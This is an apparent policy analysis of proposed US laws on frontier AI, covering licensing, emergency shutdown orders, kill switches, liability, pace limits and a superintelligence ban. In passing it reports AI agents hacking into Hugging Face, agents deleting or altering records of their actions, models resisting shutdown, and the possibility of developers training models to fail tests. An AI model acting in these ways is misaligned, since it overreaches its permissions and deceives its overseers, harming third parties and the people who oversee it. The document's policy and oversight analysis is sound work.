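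Adam Schiff revived the idea on December 3, 2026, when he announced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. Under the act, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing system. The regulator would get its evidence from IVOs, the private auditors described earlier.

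Licensing laws usually put the burden of proof on the applicant. A drug company, for example, has to show the Food and Drug Administration that its drug is safe and effective. If the MONITOR Act works the same way, an unresolved doubt about a model would be enough to delay it, even if nobody could show that a disaster was near.

The SAFE AI Act draft would instead let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. A model that met the government's safety standards could apparently be released if officials did nothing, whereas under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait. The draft also includes what the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, which would take effect almost at once, unlike most of the draft.

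Both bills depend on someone deciding what is safe enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It bases the scale on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Such a scale would help a licensing office, but nobody can measure the danger of an AI model as directly as inspectors can measure the amount of radioactive material in a building, which largely determines the building's hazard category. Agencies could probably agree on the safeguards for each level much sooner than on which models belong at that level.

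### Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without permission, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict any model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." Under the July text in the U.S. House, an order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could stop a dangerous test. It could also be narrow, for example by cutting off one group of users or allowing a model to run only with certain safeguards.

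The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order for the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

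The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer and would make the final determination on their own order.

To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, with a written finding and supporting facts. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them.

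No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days and no final order followed, it seems no court could ever decide whether it had been justified. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear challenges to final orders and have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could overturn an order only if the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order would normally stay in force during the case.

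Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for failing to report an incident. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $300 million, as much as the hypothetical developer in the earlier example expected to earn from a new model in its first month. A rich company might therefore consider ignoring an order if money were the only penalty, but anyone who willfully violated one could also go to prison for up to 10 years, a risk executives are much less likely to accept.

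### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The forum analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the bill would inform officials of many incidents but let them act only on very large ones. A developer would have to report any loss of control, but an emergency order requires a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the actual harm was probably far below this threshold. The Secretary could have argued that agents capable of such an attack might next reach a hospital or a bank, but might have had trouble supporting that with evidence.

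The word "imminent" may be less restrictive than it looks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of harm. Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might qualify even if nobody was known to be trying. A court might instead apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and the two readings differ enough that Congress should settle the question in the bill's text.

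Lori Trahan's November revision keeps the power to block dangerous models and the reliance on IVOs. Its main change would be to leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could add its own power to suspend a model. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three newest bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could therefore release a model that officials thought unsafe, as long as the danger fell below the emergency threshold.

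### Shutdown capability and Anthropic's draft

An order to stop a model is useful only if the developer can obey it. When the order arrives, the model may be running in several companies' data centers, and agents based on it may be in the middle of long tasks on customers' computers. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders sets a timeline for compliance but does not require developers to prepare for such an order.

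The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors say the power covers a system that "can cause catastrophic harm," which sounds broader than the FRONTIER Act's wording.

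The two bills appeared on the same day and partly conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorized the restriction and expressly referred to the act's section on emergency orders. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the order was unenforceable. But the requirement to build a shutdown mechanism would not conflict with the FRONTIER Act, and adding it would make emergency orders much more useful.

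Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block a model, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains. The draft uses almost the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny.

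According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and the department would have to make its own detailed case rather than rely on an evaluator's findings. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The objection is fair, and the one-sided instruction would matter most in close cases, but Calvin slightly overstates the problem because the department would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophe.

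Hashim sees the draft as an attempt by a company to protect itself after a capricious administration targeted it. He also thinks its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, that the draft does not include everything the company would like to see in law.

### One warning under four proposals

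Suppose Larkspur, now a very large developer, plans to release a model on May 11. On May 1 its outside evaluator completes an assessment and concludes that the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Larkspur disagrees and still intends to release it.

Under the MONITOR Act, the model would not yet have approval on May 1, so it would not be on the market. Officials could keep it off the market just by withholding approval. However, the approval requirement applies to release, so Larkspur's staff could presumably keep using the model.

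Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have until May 4 to refer the danger to the Secretary but could do so at once. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order the same day. If Larkspur requested a hearing on May 2, the Secretary would have to decide by June 1 and then have a week to issue a final order. A final order issued on June 1 would last until August 30. June 1 would also be the first day a court could review the evidence.

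The Secretary of Homeland Security could also act on May 1 under the Kill Switch Act, after consulting the other two officials. That speed is realistic, since in June 2026 the government sent Anthropic its export order the day after Amazon's chief executive passed on a warning.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator could wait until May 4 to report the danger, and the Commerce Department would then have to prepare its case. If the department and the judge each took a week, the order would come on May 18, a week after the release. A judge might act within a day or two in an emergency, but the department would still need enough evidence to win without deference from the judge.

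| Proposal | Who must act | Earliest point at which the model stops |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Nobody, because the model has no approval | Before May 1, for release only |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | May 1, including internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two officials | May 1 |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, then a federal judge | May 18 if each takes a week; a few days at best |

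A week's delay would be decisive if Larkspur published the model's weights on May 11, because anyone could have copied them by May 18. The delay would matter less if Larkspur kept the weights on its own servers, since few people could make a pathogen in a week.

The example assumes that an evaluator noticed the danger before release. If the danger appeared only in August, Larkspur would already have its license under the MONITOR Act, and officials would need a separate power to suspend or withdraw it. A licensing system therefore still needs emergency orders.

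### Liability for a model's unintended actions

Unlike licenses and emergency orders, liability compensates people who are harmed. It could also make developers more careful without requiring officials to judge each model.

The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a rule that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. Existing law makes such claims difficult. The federal law against hacking covers intentional break-ins, and a developer whose agent breaks into a computer by itself did not intend it. The victim could sue for negligence instead, but would have to show which precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. *A Safety and Security Framework* points out that courts have little guidance on this because no agreed standards exist.

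Suppose a customer asks Larkspur's agent to find cheap warehouse space, and the agent breaks into a logistics company's server to read its prices and deletes $2 million worth of records. In a negligence case, the two sides would argue over whether Larkspur should have tested the agent longer or restricted its internet access. Under the SAFE draft's rule, the logistics company would mainly have to show that the agent did the damage and that nobody intended it. Larkspur would then have a reason to adopt any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, including ones no court had considered.

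The rule would do less about deliberate misuse. If a criminal told the agent to break into the server, at least the criminal would have intended the action, so the rule might not apply. The rule therefore suits loss of control, where AI agents have already harmed outsiders, much better than it suits the misuse of AI to make biological weapons.

Senate negotiators considered a more traditional approach in September. Stan reports that their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block unsafe models. Under a duty of care, courts or regulators decide what is reasonable, but the duty could cover misuse that a careful developer should have foreseen.

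### The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act

Two bills from 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer for careless design, failing to warn of dangers, breaking an express promise about the system, or selling an unreasonably dangerous system. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue, and developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability.

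The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use the developers' systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documents explaining how their systems work, how they performed in tests and where they tend to fail. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

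If a radiologist relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could sue the developer under the LEAD Act and try to show that the system was defective. Under the RISE Act, a developer that had disclosed the system's weaknesses would probably be protected from such a suit, and the patient would have to sue the radiologist.

The argument for the RISE Act is that the radiologist can check the scan, knows the patient and already carries malpractice insurance, while the developer discloses information it might otherwise keep secret. But only the developer can fix the model or test it on a million other scans, and it has less reason to prevent mistakes if only the radiologist pays for them. The LEAD Act puts the cost on the developer, which is best able to improve the system, though developers might respond by withholding useful but risky medical tools.

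Neither bill was written to address catastrophes. Both expire when this Congress ends in January. Durbin and Lummis retire then, so each bill will need a new lead sponsor. Hawley could reintroduce the LEAD Act.

### Why lawsuits may not deter a catastrophe

The first obstacle is proving cause, because a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not (a probability above 50%) caused the harm. Suppose AI multiplies a novice's chance of making a weapon by 1.4, the uncertain estimate for typical tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial described earlier. For every 14 novices who succeed with AI, 10 would have succeeded without it, so the chance that AI made the difference in any one case is 4 in 14, or 29%.

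Victims who had only this statistic would lose every case, and the developer would pay nothing for the 29% of attacks that its model had made possible. If the multiplier rose above 2, victims could win every case, and the developer would pay even for attacks that would have happened anyway. Records of the attacker's conversations could show whether the model made a particular attack possible, but the developer usually holds them. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer, there might be no records.

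A developer also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose Larkspur's assets are worth $5 billion and there is a 1% chance that its model will cause the accident imagined earlier, with 10,000 deaths and a loss of about $130 billion. The expected harm is $1.3 billion, but Larkspur can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore be well worth the cost for the public but not for Larkspur's shareholders.

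Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, now about $500 million per site, and to contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion after a serious accident. An AI insurer would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes, and in late 2025 several large ones asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Even the nuclear fund would cover only about an eighth of a $130 billion loss.

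Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a model does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The award would reflect the larger risk, and the developer would pay it before a disaster, while it still had the money. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, which would limit awards in these cases.

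Legal protections written for traditional weapons can also shield AI companies when their models fail in military use, even if the companies should have anticipated the problem, according to *A Safety and Security Framework*. A 1988 Supreme Court decision generally protects contractors that followed government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. The rule gives companies little reason to look for unknown dangers.

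Liability should therefore work well for harms like the deleted records, which happen often enough for courts and insurers to learn from them and are small enough for developers to pay for. It is a poor substitute for licensing or emergency orders when a single accident could cost more than the developer owns.

### Political misuse and independent review

The objection that matters most to Anthropic is that officials might use these powers to punish companies they dislike. The June shutdown of its models makes this fear reasonable.

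Licensing gives officials the most leverage, because they can hurt a company just by not acting on its application. They do not have to accuse the developer of anything, and the developer needs approval again for its next model. The Center for American Progress already regards the informal approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a licensing system without a statute. A formal system could at least include deadlines, published standards and a right to appeal.

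Emergency orders are harder to abuse quietly. Under the July bill, the Secretary would have to put reasons in writing, send them to four congressional committees and defend them at a hearing. One clause would make these orders the only federal route for officials acting in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so those officials could not use another law to evade the safeguards. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited use by foreign military intelligence as his reason. A future Secretary could cite a similar reason and argue that the clause did not apply.

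The bill's biggest weakness is that a company could lose 45 days of sales before anyone independent examined the evidence. Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring a judge's approval first, but the public would bear the risk while the judge decided. Aviation law offers a better compromise. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an operator immediately by suspending its certificate. The operator then has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real, and the board must answer within five days. Congress could similarly let the Commerce Secretary stop a model at once and require a judge to review the order within a week or two.

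### Delay and the advantage to large companies

Licensing would delay every model it covered, including the safe ones. At last spring's pace of releases, a 90-day review would leave about six models waiting at any time. People who could use a new model to find flaws in their own software would also have to wait.

A deadline for reviewing models would help, but Congress would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. Under automatic approval, an understaffed agency would approve models it had not examined, and if models had to keep waiting, the deadline would have little effect. More staff would do more good than either rule. Emergency orders avoid most of the delay because they affect only the models that officials decide to stop.

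Licensing could also protect large companies from new competitors. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer the same complaint about their bill by pointing to its size tiers, which Rep. Obernolte's office said in a statement are meant to spare smaller companies from "navigating unnecessary federal red tape." Exemptions based on size are harder to justify for licensing, because a small laboratory with one very capable model could do as much damage as a large company. They would leave out some of the models that most need review.

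Liability tends to favor small companies, because a developer with few assets has less to lose in court. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but the premiums might keep some of those companies out of the market.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, modify and run them. This helps researchers and small businesses and reduces dependence on a few companies. But once people have copies, the developer cannot take them back.

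Emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act are meant to cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. However, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An unconnected person who downloaded the weights months earlier would not be bound and might never hear of the order. Suing the developer would not remove copies that others had already downloaded either.

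The Kill Switch Act raises a different problem for these models. Developers cannot shut down software on computers they do not control, so strictly requiring them to keep that ability would effectively ban publishing the weights of any covered model. Lieu and Moran may not want such a ban, and they should make clear in the bill whether it imposes one.

The case for requiring approval before release is much stronger for published weights than for models that stay on a developer's servers. If officials misjudge a hosted model, they can order its developer to switch it off, but they cannot recall weights once they are published. Congress could require a license to publish the weights of the most capable models and rely on emergency orders for the rest.

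Opponents can reply that Chinese developers also publish weights and do not need American permission. If those developers are only months behind, a US license would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months and might push American researchers toward Chinese models. This objection is strong for models that Chinese developers have already matched, but weaker for a model with a new and dangerous ability, because a few months could give hospitals and utilities time to repair their software, which was the aim of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

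## Limits on the speed of AI development and proposed bans

Licenses and emergency orders apply to one model at a time. Some members of Congress also want to limit how quickly developers move from one model to the next, or to ban certain systems. Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.

### Why some proposals regulate pace

Rules for individual models work only if officials can examine each model before the next one makes their findings obsolete. But a developer can use a new model to help build its successor as soon as training ends, well before release.

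If a developer takes 12 months to build its next model, and each new model shortens the following cycle by 30%, the first five cycles would last 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 months. A three-month review would take up a quarter of the first cycle but outlast the fifth. Officials would have to finish the fifth review in about three weeks to keep it to a quarter of the cycle.

Nobody knows whether development will speed up like this. Experiments need computing power and time, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. But there is some early evidence of a speedup. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s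 AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. AI is best suited to tasks with a clear goal, so the speedup on more open-ended work may be smaller.

The main objection to limiting the pace of AI development is that it slows useful abilities along with dangerous ones, whereas rules for individual models can at least target the dangerous ones. The case for limiting pace is therefore weak unless reviews of models can't keep up with development, which would make it much stronger.

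### The SAFE draft's bounds on growth

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs." CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight," which Hashim and colleagues interpret as effectively a power to ban fully automated AI research.

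The draft gives CAISI these powers without requiring it to use them, so an administration that disliked regulation could set no limits. The draft is also unclear about who would choose the limits. If developers choose their own, a company could promise not to increase its computing power more than tenfold a year and never come near that limit. The sponsors could prevent this by letting CAISI reject limits that are too generous.

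### How to measure growth, and how to evade a limit

Computing power is the easiest input to measure, because developers already track it closely and large data centers are hard to hide. But it is an imperfect guide to capability, because algorithms also improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a year of better algorithms would be equivalent to nearly three times as much computing power, even if the actual amount were frozen, and to about eight times as much if developers were allowed to triple it.

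A developer could also shift computing power to work the rule did not count. If the limit covered only the final training run, the developer could use more for small experiments, generating training data, or running thousands of AI systems as researchers. A limit on all computing power used for development would be harder to evade, but officials would have to distinguish research from serving customers, and both often use the same chips.

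Test scores are closer to what officials care about. Suppose a rule allows Larkspur, the imaginary developer, to double its best model's time horizon every six months. Its best model starts at 20 hours, and six months later Larkspur finishes one that reaches 60 hours. That increase should have taken nine and a half months at the permitted rate, so Larkspur might have to leave the model unused for another three and a half. It could not have been sure of this beforehand, because developers learn exactly what a model can do only by training and testing it.

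Such a limit would also give Larkspur a reason to seek low scores, whereas developers now want high ones. Larkspur could give the model poor tools during the test or train it to fail certain tasks. Even if Larkspur didn't manipulate the test, the scores might be too imprecise for such a limit, since METR's measurements could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

Another option is to measure how much of the research AI does. Counting code is a poor method because an AI system can write nearly all of a company's code while people still decide what to build. Counting decisions is better, but a company could have an employee approve whatever the AI proposed. Someone who approved 500 experiments in an eight-hour day would spend less than a minute on each. Evaluators could look for such automatic approval by checking how long reviewers take and how often they reject a proposal.

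The most practical version of the oversight rule might cover only a few large decisions. For example, it could require a named person to approve each major training run after reading an account of what AI had contributed to it. That would be easier to audit than a percentage, though it would not stop the company from developing AI very quickly.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill in September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most tasks or one that could plan humanity's destruction or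 loss of power and act on the plan.

The sponsors apparently narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered much of what people call AGI. A system that only equals people might not meet the new definition, but the bill's second prohibition could still cover it.

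This prohibition applies to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, including for internal use.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Ten thousand top chips from 2023, running at full speed, could perform that many operations in under 12 days.

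The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who violated the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty."

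The pause could last a long time even if nobody intended it to. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A similar delay in confirming the head of the AI department could prolong the pause for years. AI companies would have a strong reason to help the department get started, but also to press it to adopt weak rules quickly.

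### Whether the ban would reach today's systems

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models that people already use. The sponsors' own statements support this. They say in their press release that current models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI," and the bill forbids both abilities. The table compares five of the six forbidden traits with evidence described earlier.

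| Listed trait | Evidence in current models |
|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | METR attributes most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI |
| Can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Models do well on written biology problems, but mid-2025 models gave novices little or no help in the laboratory |
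| Can deceive humans | Some of OpenAI's agents tried to delete or alter records of their actions |
| Can modify its own functions | Agents can rewrite some of the software that runs them, which may or may not count |

The criticism is right about the text. At least three of the traits already exist to some degree. Only the first has a qualifier like "greatly," and that qualifier would not help a developer whose model can automate research. The penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Someone who kept a downloaded model or invested in a developer after reading the sponsors' press release might have trouble claiming ignorance.

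Casar defended the bill in September, two months before Reason's article, saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He also argued that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, Roll Call reports. That addresses the charge that he wants to end all AI development, but not the charge that the list of traits is too broad.

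According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so developers might be able to repair existing models instead of withdrawing them. That could work for a model that resists shutdown commands, but it would work much less well for one that can speed up AI research, because that ability comes from the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

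*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the summer's hacking incidents as evidence that companies have already lost control, so Sanders and Casar may consider it reasonable to restrict current models. If they do, they should openly defend a ban on existing products, because a ban on superintelligence sounds like a rule about the future.

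Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill, but notes that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports an AI agency in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* and is open to a temporary pause of perhaps several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. He objected to the September 3 version, but the bill still includes the permanent ban.

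### Casar's narrower ban and the monitoring bills

In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. He said on a podcast that it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans, according to Reason. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, but that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

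The effect of a ban would depend heavily on how it defined the prohibited research. A ban on using AI to improve AI would forbid an engineer from asking a chatbot to fix an error in training code. A ban on research with no human involvement would be easy to evade by keeping one person in the process. Between these extremes, Congress could forbid developers from letting AI systems choose experiments, run them and act on the results without human approval. This would resemble the SAFE draft's oversight rule, but Congress would impose it directly instead of leaving the decision to CAISI.

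Other bills would have the government gather information first. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Federal evaluators could request companies' internal figures on this, according to Whitesides's office, though that is a weaker power than being able to demand them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that CAISI also write guidelines for managing rapid improvement.

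The AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, would have the Energy Department prepare options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. In March, Sanders proposed a blunter limit on inputs, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards. Inspectors could easily check for new buildings, but existing data centers would keep running, and the limit would affect hospitals' use of AI as much as research on superintelligence.

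### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Congress had not imposed such a block. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

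California's unfair competition law lets judges order a company to stop an unfair practice, even if no other statute forbids it. Private plaintiffs must first show that they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court made this easier for organizations by ruling that money spent countering a threat to their mission can count as such a loss.

Winning will be much harder. The executives' warnings show that they knew of a risk, but many lawful businesses are risky. A judge would have to decide how much risk is unfair, define which research must stop, and then supervise the companies for years. Courts often leave such choices to legislatures. If the plaintiffs won, executives could also start keeping their fears to themselves, which would deprive the public of useful warnings. The plaintiffs are more likely to obtain information than to win, if the suit gets far enough for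 them to demand internal documents.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposals

Companies have promised to stop if they cannot develop AI safely. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which cites such commitments by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, complained in September that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to honor them.

Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model, as Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and is meant to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

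The training delay probably has very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks.

Delaying one developer can postpone a dangerous capability by much less than the length of the delay. Suppose three developers are on course to reach the capability in 300, 310 and 320 days. If the leader loses 42 days, the second developer reaches it on day 310, so the capability arrives only 10 days later. If the leader also uses the delay to find better training methods and makes up 36 of the 42 days, it gets there on day 306, and the gain falls to six days. Delaying only the second or third developer would gain no time. To gain the full 42 days, all three would have to slow their work,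 including their smaller experiments.

Anthropic's delay may still be worthwhile, because six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model whether or not it delays the next breakthrough. The 14-day wait also tests pacing more directly than the training delay does, because it interrupts the use of one model to speed up work on the next and will recur with every new model.

OpenAI has proposed policies that would apply to other companies too. Its June blueprint for federal regulation would have CAISI measure recursive self-improvement, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). More recently, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future," Hashim and colleagues report. Officials could use CAISI's measurements to tell when to act, but measurement would not slow any company down. Anthropic's step requires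 it to give something up now, while OpenAI's proposals could achieve more, but only if Congress adopts them and adds a limit on the speed of development.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. Companies have a legal reason to involve the government, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products can violate antitrust law.

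### What enforcement would need

Any limit on pace would require officials to know who has large amounts of computing power and what they are doing with it. The largest AI data centers use hundreds of megawatts and are easy to find. But the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill is low enough that 1,000 top chips from 2023 could reach it in about four months at full speed. Those chips would draw a little over a megawatt, so a building that housed them would not stand out among ordinary commercial buildings. Officials would therefore need records of chip sales and reports from cloud companies as well as inspections.

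Even chip sales are hard to track. Hashim and colleagues report that at a December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed Nvidia's Jensen Huang on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips sent to Megaspeed, a company at the center of allegations that chips were diverted to China. Inspectors would also have to determine how the chips were used. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but a chip looks the same whether it was used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors would need trustworthy logs or access to the software.

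Internal research is even harder to monitor. Small experiments that use a tiny fraction of a company's computing power may produce a new training method that can make a large training run unnecessary. The SAFE draft's evaluators, who would work inside companies, could see some of this research. They would also need help from employees, which is another reason to protect whistleblowers.

A domestic limit cannot bind foreign developers. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and his bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances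 while preserving access to current, safe applications. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would limit training and let each side verify compliance by tracking chips.

The United States has some leverage because it and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. But a treaty based on computing power would need lower thresholds as training methods improved, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection. Negotiators would also have to persuade China to admit inspectors to its data centers and Congress to let foreign inspectors into American ones.
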